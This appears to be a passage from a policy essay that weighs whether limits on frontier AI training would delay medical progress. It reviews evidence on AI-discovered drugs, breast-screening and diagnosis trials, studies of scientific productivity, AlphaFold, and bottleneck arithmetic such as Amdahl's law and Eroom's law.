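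Takeda then compared the drug directly with deucravacitinib, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that also blocks TYK2. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that skin cleared completely in 35% of patients on zasocitinib and 14% on deucravacitinib. The rate of serious adverse events was 3% with zasocitinib, under 1% with the placebo and 1.5% with apremilast, according to AJMC (2026), a journal of health-care management, though Takeda saw no new safety problem. The FDA is giving the drug a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027.

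If regulators approve zasocitinib, some people will call it the first AI-discovered drug on the market. Nimbus Therapeutics, which later sold the drug to Takeda, designed it with Schrödinger. The review *Current status of computational approaches for small molecule drug discovery* credits structure-based design, in which chemists use the shape of the target to work out which molecules will fit it. Schrödinger's software uses the laws of physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind. This differs from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data. Researchers also already knew about the drug's target, TYK2, and deucravacitinib, which acts on the same target, has been on sale since 2022.

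In *Evolving Drug Discovery*, an essay for an industry blog, Nimbus's chief executive wonders whether AI is new or just "a more compelling description of computational approaches we have used for years" (Kazimi, 2026). The label matters less to him than whether the tools help to move the right molecules forward.

Whether zasocitinib is called an AI success does matter for the tradeoff argument, though, because the drug came from a physics program that needs no frontier model. It was in human trials before ChatGPT existed, so Takeda's patients would have it under any of the proposed pauses.

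### Programmes that failed

In January 2020, DSP-1181 entered human trials and was widely described as the first AI-designed drug to do so. Exscientia and its Japanese partner had finished the exploratory research in under 12 months, compared with the usual time of about four and a half years. Two years later, the partner disclosed that it had abandoned the drug for not meeting the Phase 1 trial's criteria.

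BenevolentAI's eczema treatment, BEN-2293, proved safe in 91 adults but did not reduce itching or inflammation enough. The company soon announced up to 180 layoffs. Verge Genomics used AI to choose a treatment for motor neurone disease, but a marker of nerve damage rose in patients when it should have fallen. Schrödinger dropped a cancer drug in August 2025 after it caused two deaths in a Phase 1 trial.

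Recursion's REC-994 looked more promising in Phase 2, where brain malformations shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on the placebo. But longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and in May 2025 the company dropped the drug along with two others. Recursion is still developing REC-4881, which reduced patients' bowel polyps by a median of 43% after 13 weeks, but that figure comes from 12 people in a trial without a placebo group.

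Other programmes ended for lack of money. Bristol Myers Squibb dropped an Exscientia molecule while cutting costs, and Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) argues that much of the field's slow progress may have little to do with the technology. Drug companies also worried about tariffs and pressure on prices.

These failures show that a drug can be designed quickly and still aim at the wrong target. They do not show that AI makes drugs worse, because most drugs fail in trials anyway. The AI in these programmes was specialised, so a limit on frontier training would not have saved the companies money or the patients time.

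### Time saved before trials and overall

Insilico says it takes 12 to 18 months to choose a molecule for final laboratory and animal testing, and that the usual time is two and a half to four years. The *TechBio 3.0* review puts the usual time at three to five years. Rentosertib took roughly 18 months at this stage, which is one to three and a half years less than usual, depending on the estimate used.

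Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, which tend to publicise their fastest projects. IntuitionLabs found no independent study that had checked them across several companies. The companies look slower in Haque and Sai-Palm's figures, which put the median time from founding to first Phase 1 trial at six and a half years.

A drug typically takes about 15 years to go from the choice of a target to approval. Saving one to three and a half of those years matters a good deal to patients if the drug works, but it is a much smaller reduction than the three-quarters that some projects cut from their first stage. Kazimi, who works in the industry, thinks that sending better molecules into trials may help more than sending them sooner, because discovery takes only about the first four years of a process that lasts a decade or more.

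Rentosertib also moved through its trials fairly quickly, going from Phase 1 to Phase 3 in a little over four and a half years, compared with an average of almost six. However, Insilico went straight from a 71-patient study to Phase 3, and many companies would run a larger Phase 2 trial first. A company could make that business decision about any drug.

The same timetable explains much of the record. A drug that entered Phase 1 in January 2020 and progressed at the average speed would win approval in mid-2030, so the lack of approvals in 2026 is little evidence that AI has failed, though it is no evidence of success either. Investors have sometimes expected results much sooner. Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind's parent company set up to find drugs with AlphaFold's successors, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. By July it had still not named a drug candidate, and Hassabis, who runs it,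 had moved the forecast for its first trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

### General models in the laboratory

Drugs take so long to develop that those now in late trials reflect the AI of about 2020. General models have improved greatly since then, and drug companies have begun using them daily. Kazimi reports that coding agents helped Nimbus spend about a week rewriting and extending a large program that compares the shapes of molecules, a job that might once have taken months. His chemists also use agents to combine published papers, experimental data and calculations.

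A limit on frontier training would delay better versions of these agents. How much patients would lose is unclear, because Kazimi describes faster work on particular tasks but does not say how much sooner any drug will enter trials. He also warns that speed without judgment can "generate more noise".

Sherman (2026), chief innovation officer at the drug company PsiThera, argues in *Beyond Language* that drug discovery needs a different kind of AI. Sherman accepts that language models help teams organise information and suggest ideas quickly, but thinks a lot is still missing. If Sherman is right, a delay to frontier models would set back the paperwork and programming more than the chemistry.

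Some findings in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review, seem to support this view. On several biology tests, small specialised models matched or beat much larger ones. GPN-Star, with 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), predicted the effects of genetic variants better than Evo 2, which has 40 billion. But Evo 2 is also a biological model, trained on DNA, so the comparison shows that larger models are not always better in biology, not whether biologists would be better off without the next version of a general-purpose model such as Claude.

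Stanford HAI also describes a competition to design proteins that attach to part of the Nipah virus, which causes a deadly brain infection. Of more than 1,000 designs, 99 attached to their target and none neutralised it. Eight of the nine designs made with Mosaic, a method that combines several specialised tools with tuning by experts, attached to the target, but this is still an early step towards a treatment.

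### Breast screening

The best evidence that AI already improves care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this standard procedure or to screening with a program called Transpara, which gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Most of the scored mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest score went to two. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

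Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. They did 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same. In countries short of radiologists, the time saved could go to patients waiting for other scans.

Finding more cancers does not always help, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between a clear mammogram and the next one due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, which is what the trial was designed to test. Nobody yet knows whether using AI prevents deaths, because finding out would take many more years of follow-up.

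Because Transpara does only one job, a limit on training frontier models would not have prevented the MASAI trial or taken the program away from the clinics that use it, but rules for clinical AI could have. If a regulator had insisted on evidence of fewer deaths, women would have been denied the program for a decade or more. MASAI would have provided the evidence if the regulator had instead asked for a randomised trial of accuracy.

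AI can also find disease that nobody was looking for. In NOTIFY-1, an American trial with 173 patients, a specialised program spotted calcium in the heart's arteries on chest scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. Researchers told some of the patients and their doctors about it, and about half of these patients had a prescription for a statin within six months, compared with 7% of those who weren't told. Statins prevent heart attacks, so the prescriptions probably helped some patients, although the trial was too small to show it.

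### Diagnosis in simulated cases

General models have produced their most striking medical results in diagnosis. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system coordinates AI models as they ask about a patient's history, order tests and make a diagnosis. MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through the same simulated cases. The company summarised the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

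| Cases | Correct diagnoses by MAI-DxO | Correct diagnoses by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could consult reference materials on the hard cases. In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, physicians could not use their normal tools and got about 20% right, while the AI got 85.5%. The two versions may have used different physicians and cases, but part of the earlier gap probably arose because the physicians lacked those tools. The emergency cases are more relevant to ordinary care, and the AI still did much better than the physicians on them.

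However, the patients in both sets were simulated. In a written case, somebody has already noticed the relevant symptoms and recorded them clearly, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom, describe it badly or leave before the test. A generalist stuck on a very hard case would also normally call a specialist. The study shows that the AI reasons very well from the information it receives, but a hospital would still have to find out whether patients recover faster or die less often when doctors use it.

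In another experiment, somewhat closer to practice, researchers gave OpenAI's o1-preview the records of 76 real emergency patients. Experts judged the diagnoses without knowing whether each came from the model or a physician. Stanford HAI reports that the model was exactly right or very close in 67% to 83% of cases, depending on how much information was available, and did better than two experienced physicians at every stage. But it worked from notes that hospital staff had already written, and its answers did not affect anyone's treatment.

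Unlike the drug and mammogram results, these results depended on frontier training. The 2025 version of MAI-DxO ran on OpenAI's o3, a general model more capable than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months, which could have delayed such a model by half a year or longer. If a pause began now, today's diagnostic systems would keep running, and hospitals could use the time to test them.

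### From scores to patient outcomes

Stanford HAI's main conclusion about medicine is that AI's high test scores have not reliably led to better results for patients. *State of Clinical AI*, which Stanford HAI cites, reviewed over 500 studies and found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. An analysis of those authorised up to 2024 found that only 2.4% of the devices with any clinical study had data from a randomised trial.

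Most of the devices entered the market because their makers showed that they were similar to a product already on sale. This route gets useful programs to patients quickly, as opponents of stricter rules would want, but it also means that for most of these devices nobody knows how much patients would lose if a new rule delayed them.

General models can also give dangerous advice while scoring well overall. In a test called NOHARM, leading language models made 11.8 to 14.6 severely harmful recommendations per 100 cases. About three quarters of these were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. Doctors overlook tests too, so these figures alone do not show that patients would be safer without the models.

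Some hospitals have reported fewer deaths after introducing specialised programs that warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. At the University of California, San Diego, a program called COMPOSER monitors more than 150 measurements for each patient. Deaths from sepsis fell by 17%, or 1.9 percentage points, after its introduction, and its developers estimate that it saves 50 lives a year. Their study compared patients before and after, so other improvements in care could explain part of the fall.

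Stanford HAI attributes an 18.7% fall in deaths to another warning system, in use at 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals. The same figure appears in a 2022 study of five Johns Hopkins hospitals, but there it describes only the difference between patients whose doctors or nurses responded to the alert within three hours and patients whose alert went unanswered for longer. Wards that respond quickly to alerts may also give better care in other ways. Even so, if either program prevents only half as many deaths as these figures suggest, it has probably done more for survival than any drug in the trials described above.

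The most widely adopted clinical tools of 2025 were programs that write doctors' notes, and these use general language models. Besides saving time, they may let doctors see more patients. Northwestern Medicine found that doctors who used one for most appointments saw 11 more patients a month. Existing models write notes well enough that hospitals would lose little in this area from a pause.

Rapid progress in general models also makes them harder to evaluate. A randomised trial with enough patients to detect a difference in deaths takes years, and the developer has usually replaced the model by the time the results appear. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and doctors now use much stronger systems that no such trial has tested. If developers released new models more slowly, researchers could finish a trial while hospitals were still using the tested model.

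## How much AI has sped up scientific research

AI now saves scientists hours of desk work every week, and in mathematics it has solved problems that people had worked on for decades. It is much less clear that biologists are making discoveries any faster. Most studies count papers or ask scientists how much time they save, because those things are easy to measure, and a few try to judge the quality of the work. The claim that restricting AI delays medical progress depends on how fast a whole field makes discoveries, which is harder to measure. Counting papers isn't enough, because extra papers don't help patients unless they lead to further progress.

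### Time saved and ideas waiting for a test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) is one of the broadest accounts of how scientists use AI. It is a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fifteen of its 18 authors work at Google or Google DeepMind, which make AI that scientists use. The team analysed 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

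Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week, about 16% of a 45-hour week, and they put most of that time back into research. They used general models mainly for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised models for predictions in their own subject. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds complement each other. If so, restricting only general models would also make specialised ones less useful to scientists.

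AI helped much less in the laboratory. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

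The scientists came from online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models are far better now, so the slowdown may have disappeared, but the programmers' misjudgment is a reason to treat the seven hours with caution. A longer list of hypotheses is also useful only if they are good, and Codreanu said in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the team had not looked at their quality, though he suspected many were worth considering.

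Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) classified 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists mostly used Claude to analyse data and write. They used it less to generate ideas and collect data, which they had rated as the most important parts of their work. They hardly used it for the tasks it was least able to do, including most physical ones.

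*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found much the same among 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT, with reading and writing making up more than half of their scientific messages. All three authors work for OpenAI or are its paid contractors. In their survey, which measured expectations rather than actual gains in speed, 98% of scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that only 250 people answered, and that they were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI.

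The Pistoia Alliance, a life sciences association, surveyed 300 drug industry leaders in spring 2026. According to R&D World, 54% saw AI delivering value in paperwork for regulators, while 1% saw it delivering value in the wet lab.

### Papers per scientist

Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later published. The researchers examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, more than half of them at least partly about medicine. They trained a language model to recognise papers whose authors had used AI in the research, and found about 311,000, or 0.75%.

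AI probably caused only part of that difference. Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had published at least one AI paper as an AI user, and scientists who publish more have more chances to meet that standard. Suppose that every paper has a 1% chance of involving AI, whoever writes it. A scientist with 50 papers would have a 39% chance of counting as an AI user, compared with 5% for a scientist with five papers. AI users would then be far more productive on average even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing scientists with similar early careers, and the gap persisted, but they acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

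Much of the AI in the study is also old. Two of the most common methods were support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques that scientists used long before ChatGPT. No proposed limit on frontier models would stop scientists from using them.

The best-known study of how language models affect scientific output is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To find out who was using a language model, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and looked for the same word patterns in later ones. They then compared each author's output before and after the first abstract that matched with the output of similar authors who had no matches.

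Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors' output of papers rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the field, after they began using language models. In biology, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, at 89%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing in English, which doesn't make experiments faster. The estimates may also be too high, because an author's use of a language model can only be detected when they submit a paper, so the recorded date of adoption will tend to fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also expect newer models to have much larger effects than the ones they studied.

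An experiment can avoid the problem by assigning access to AI at random. In March 2026, researchers at Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. The same team also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents by choice, and they produced more than non-adopters. Anyone who compared only users and non-users would have attributed the whole difference to AI.

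| Study | Researchers | Comparison | Difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Natural scientists, 1980–2025 | AI users with non-users | 3 times as many papers |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Authors of preprints, 2018–2024 | Before and after first detected use, relative to similar non-users | 36% more papers in mathematics, physics and related fields, 53% more in biology, 60% more in social science |
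| Anthropic | Social scientists, 2026 | Random assignment | 14% more projects started, no more papers |

The estimates get smaller as the comparison gets stricter, though the studies also cover different subjects and tools. The experiment could have missed a real effect of coding agents on the number of papers produced, because six months is short for a social scientist to finish a paper and many people in the control group were using AI anyway. Of those with free access, 42% used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the others. If AI raised the output of that additional 7% by half, the group's average would rise by less than 4%, which would be hard to detect among a few hundred people.

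### Better work or only more of it

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined the quality of papers, using publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without traces of a language model, but a lower chance among papers with them. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference.

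Editors can no longer treat polished, intricate writing as a sign that the author took care over the research, because anyone can now produce it in seconds with AI. Reviewers therefore need longer to tell a good paper from a bad one, and more papers are arriving. None of this proves that the average paper got worse.

To test whether AI changes what scientists study, Hao and colleagues mapped papers by subject, placing similar ones close together, and measured how widely random batches spread out. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working in parallel without building on each other's results. The most likely reason is that AI users choose subjects with plentiful data. In medicine, that would favour common cancers over rare diseases.

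The measurements do not establish their abstract's broader claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that science as a whole studies. AI papers cover a narrower range than other papers, but they are less than 1% of the total, and the other scientists may be studying as wide a range as ever.

Language models may broaden what researchers read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted them were 12% more likely to cite books and cited slightly newer work. Most scientists in the Google survey told Codreanu's team that AI had broadened research agendas, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

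### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold is a better test than paper counts because it changed one step of biological research very quickly. Working out a protein's structure used to take months or years of costly experiments. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* describes how Google DeepMind put predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins into a free public database in July 2021. A year later the database held more than 200 million, compared with fewer than 200,000 structures that experimenters had determined in half a century.

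The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies research policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Google DeepMind publicised the analysis in 2025. When researchers fire X-rays at a protein crystal, they need a first guess at the structure to make sense of the pattern, and AlphaFold supplies one, which helps explain the increase. But keen structural biologists were probably quicker to adopt AlphaFold, so the 40% figure may have some of the same bias as the publication studies.

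AlphaFold2's predicted protein structures can also help in the search for drugs. In *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery* (2024), Lyu and colleagues used them to look for molecules that would attach to two receptors in the brain. They succeeded about as often as when they used structures from experiments.

AlphaFold increased the number of available protein structures more than a thousandfold, which is a crude measure of productivity, and made the researchers who determine structures perhaps 40% more productive. The effect on treatments must be smaller still, because knowing a protein's structure is not enough to tell whether the protein is the right target for a drug. It is too early to measure that effect by counting drug approvals.

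### A study that MIT disowned

Economists believed for only a few months that they had a direct measurement of AI's effect on discovery in a physical science. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and newspapers reported it widely.

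A computer scientist then raised doubts about the paper with the two economists, who reported them to the university. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Toner-Rodgers had by then left the university. The affair isn't evidence for or against the claim that AI speeds up materials science. But anyone who still relies on the 44% figure needs other evidence, and the paper had seemed so valuable because little other evidence existed.

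### Famous problems solved in 2026

In mathematics, the change is clear from individual results. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, reports that in July Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, shortly after ChatGPT had solved two other major open problems. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September, the first solution in 20 years to one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Howlett writes that a few months earlier, any one of the July results could have won a young mathematician a permanent job.

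Suvrat Raju, a professor in Bengaluru, built a set of 50 theoretical physics problems from colleagues' unpublished findings, so that no model could have seen the answers in its training data. Each problem would take a leading physicist about a day. In September, Raju reported that the best models solved about 60% of an early set. When the full set was ready, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of it (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*).

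When Raju's team then showed Astra the official solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in the solutions. After these were corrected, Astra had 49 of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. In October another physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had needed ten hours to reproduce the core of a doctoral thesis that had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation.

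These results are more relevant to the tradeoff argument than most drug candidates are, because they came from frontier models. Raju began the project after a leading model failed on one of his own problems about six months before Kagan-Kans's article appeared. If training had halted then, theoretical physicists would have lost a great deal of help.

There is no longer serious doubt that AI has sped up the solving of well-defined problems in mathematics and physics. But calculation is only part of physics. Kagan-Kans notes that the field's most important questions are so open that nobody knows how quickly AI can help, and that its results have to agree with experiments. Many mathematicians also object that a proof nobody understands is poor progress.

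On 23 September, Anthropic announced that a system of about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes.

An argument about credit soon followed. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

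The dispute affects how much the case proves. If the agents found the system unaided, they did in a day what had taken a specialist team far longer, but if people pointed them towards it, the search was fast and the idea was partly human. MIT Technology Review's Japanese-language article *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) describes a broader objection that calling AI the discoverer misrepresents how people build knowledge together with a growing set of tools.

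What the enzymes do matters more for medicine than who deserves the credit, and in early October nobody knew what they do. Finding a promising stretch of DNA in a database took 21 hours, but learning its function requires making the enzymes and testing them in cells.

### Whether AI could slow science down

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that speeding up individual research tasks might not speed up science as a whole, and could even slow it down. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they note that scientists publish vastly more papers than they did a century ago, yet by several measures the rate of important discoveries has stayed flat or fallen. If progress isn't limited by a shortage of papers, producing more of them will not help. Kapoor and Narayanan compare it to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth.

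They also think AI could make things worse. It could add many routine papers, making new ideas harder to notice. Scientists who use AI without understanding it also make mistakes. One common mistake is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data and makes a model look more accurate than it is. In an earlier study, Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage had affected 294 papers across 17 fields.

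Their deepest worry is that good predictions can remove the pressure to find a better theory. Astronomers who believed the Sun went round the Earth could predict the planets' positions quite well by adding circles to their model. With modern AI they could have predicted them even better, and might have kept the wrong theory for longer.

The results of 2026 weaken part of this argument. Kapoor and Narayanan were writing mostly about AI that helps people produce papers and predictions, whereas the mathematics models solved problems that people already considered important. AI can also do some of the work at the bottleneck. Andreas Karch, a physicist in Texas who wrote one of the faulty solutions in Raju's test, now has Astra check one of his old papers a day, and it nearly always finds something to point out.

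Progress may also have slowed because the easy discoveries are gone and each new one takes more work. In that case, science needs a cheap supply of extra work.

The argument is strongest where checking remains slow, and scientists did report a growing backlog to Codreanu's team. But a backlog doesn't necessarily mean that research has slowed. A laboratory that can test 20 ideas a year is better off choosing from 200 than from 20, provided that somebody can tell which are the most promising. AI would slow the laboratory down only if weak ideas crowded out good ones that it would otherwise have tested, and nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

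### Why mathematics is a poor guide to biology

Mathematics suits AI so well because answers can often be checked quickly and conclusively, as happened with the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns systems of polynomials that turn one set of numbers into another. According to it, whenever such a system meets a certain condition on its derivatives, a second system of polynomials can undo it. Claude Fable refuted this with a counterexample short enough to fit in a social media post. A computer can verify the counterexample in moments by confirming algebraically that the condition holds and that two different inputs give the same output, which means that nothing can undo the system.

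When answers can be checked quickly, an AI system can try thousands of them and learn from the results. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that this method has improved on results in mathematics that had stood for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, so a system gets few results to learn from and gets them late. Each test also gives only part of the answer. If a drug fails to shrink a tumour in mice, the target may be wrong, the dose too low or the mouse a bad model of the disease.

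Robots can speed up some of this. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

Bench work limits how much AI can speed up a project. If a biologist's project needs four weeks at the computer and six at the bench, eliminating the computer work would still leave six weeks, so the biologist could finish at most two-thirds more projects in a year. A mathematician has no bench work and so doesn't face this limit. Anthropic's economists drew up similar scenarios for statistics and computer science, which involve little physical work. They estimated that present models could roughly double output, and that automating every non-physical step could raise it as much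 as 15 or 16 times. They present these figures as results of their assumptions, not as forecasts.

Some biology is done entirely on computers. Researchers who compare genomes or look for patterns in hospital records could see gains closer to those in mathematics, at least until they need to confirm their findings. AI companies also accept that laboratory work is only part of the problem. Anthropic writes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that speeding up drug development has a lot to do with policy and operations as well as science.

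AI may speed up laboratory work most by helping biologists choose better experiments. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind research agent. Within two days, it suggested five explanations and ranked the team's own first, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*. The team had found that the superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species.

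Penadés later told New Scientist that the pieces of the answer had already been published in separate papers, so Co-Scientist had less to work out than the story suggests. His team would still have had to do the experiments that proved the answer right, but Google DeepMind thinks that starting with the right hypothesis would have saved them years.

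## What sets the pace from discovery to treatment

The tradeoff argument assumes that faster research leads to earlier treatment. Starting with the right hypothesis may save a laboratory years, but patients benefit only if later steps do not use up the time saved. How far the assumption holds depends on which steps AI can shorten and whether treatments have to queue for the others.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

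Suppose AI speeds up one part of a process and leaves the rest alone. If that part takes a share *s* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If the part of a process that takes a fraction *s* of the total time becomes *k* times faster, it then takes *s*/*k* of the original time, while the rest still takes 1 − *s*. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

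If a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with 4 years of research before human trials and 8 years of trials and review, then *s* is one third.

| Speed of the early research | Early research | Trials and review | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | None |
| Twice as fast | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 1.2 times |
| Ten times as fast | 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.43 times |
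| Instantaneous | 0 years | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 times |

Making early research ten times faster would cut the total time from discovery to treatment by less than a third, and making it instantaneous would save only five more months. Halving the length of the trials would save four years, as much as eliminating early research.

Faster, Please! reports that Goldman Sachs estimated AI could shorten the path to market by 20% to 25%, or about three years. About half of the time saved would come from the earliest stage of discovery, and much of the rest from recruiting patients and analysing trial data more quickly.

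Real projects have more than two parts. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, divides scientific problems into five kinds of bottleneck, including deep insight and routine labour such as cleaning data, and warns that they are not independent. A good idea can make a year of experiments unnecessary, which saves more time than doing the same experiments faster. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes a fixed list of steps.

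### Why better candidates can matter more than speed

AI could also change which drugs enter trials. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials each year and 8 of them, the average rate, eventually reach the market. If AI arrives in year 0, the first drugs researchers start work on with its help would normally reach patients in year 12.

If AI makes the early research ten times as fast, those drugs start arriving after 8.4 years, still at 8 a year. If AI instead saves no time but doubles the share of drugs that pass Phase 2, from 29% to 58%, they start arriving after 12 years, at 16 a year. By year 30, patients would have 144 of these drugs without AI, 173 with faster research and 288 with better candidates. Faster research delivers more drugs at first, but better candidates overtake it in less than 16 years, because faster research saves time only once while the higher success rate adds 8 drugs every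 year.

Faster laboratories might also produce more candidates, which would narrow the gap if companies could afford to test them. The doubling is also invented, and IQVIA's figures show no such improvement in Phase 2 so far, though there is plenty of room for one. According to *Sources & Evidence*, Hwang and colleagues followed 640 new treatments that entered the decisive trials between 1998 and 2008, and 54% failed, mostly because they did not work well enough.

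Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that a modest improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts patients' responses can help drug discovery more than testing ten times as many molecules. An AI model that made these predictions more accurate could therefore help patients more than one that produced molecules faster.

### Eroom's law

Drug research has gained powerful new tools before, with disappointing results. In 2012, Scannell and three other analysts coined the term "Eroom's law" for the long rise in the cost of each new drug. They found that the number of drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had fallen roughly 80-fold since 1950. During those decades, chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became enormously faster.

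They suggested four causes:

- A new drug has to improve on all the good old ones, many of which are now cheap.
- Regulators demand more evidence after each disaster and rarely relax the rules later.
- Companies added people and money without checking whether they helped.
- Researchers relied too much on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single target, which may predict effects in patients less well than older methods did.

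Better AI would do little about the first two. It could correct the fourth by helping researchers choose targets, or worsen it if companies used it to design even more molecules for bad targets.

The decline has eased in the past decade. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, credits this partly to genetics, which helps researchers predict what will work, and partly to a shift towards cancer and rare diseases, where the burden for approval is often lower. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist by training, co-founded a project that campaigns for faster clinical trials.

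Eroom's law is a reason not to assume that better laboratory tools will automatically produce more drugs. But it describes cost, and a drug can become more expensive to develop without arriving any later. It also doesn't show that the tools were useless, since the number of drugs developed per dollar might have fallen even faster without them.

### Where treatments get stuck

In *Hard Drugs* (2025), a podcast about medical innovation, Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen follow a treatment from discovery to patients and ask where AI could help. Trefethen says he often meets two outlooks. Many of his friends in San Francisco expect hundreds of millions of AI agents to work out which few experiments would teach us how to prevent illness. People who develop drugs are more likely to say that biology is very complicated and that most of the obstacles come after discovery. Intelligence could do more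 about some of the obstacles he and Dattani discuss than about others.

| Obstacle | What AI could do | What would stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a drug | Propose targets, molecules and new uses for old drugs | Confirming the ideas in cells and animals |
| Poor animal models | Predict which results will carry over to people | Collecting human data to check the predictions |
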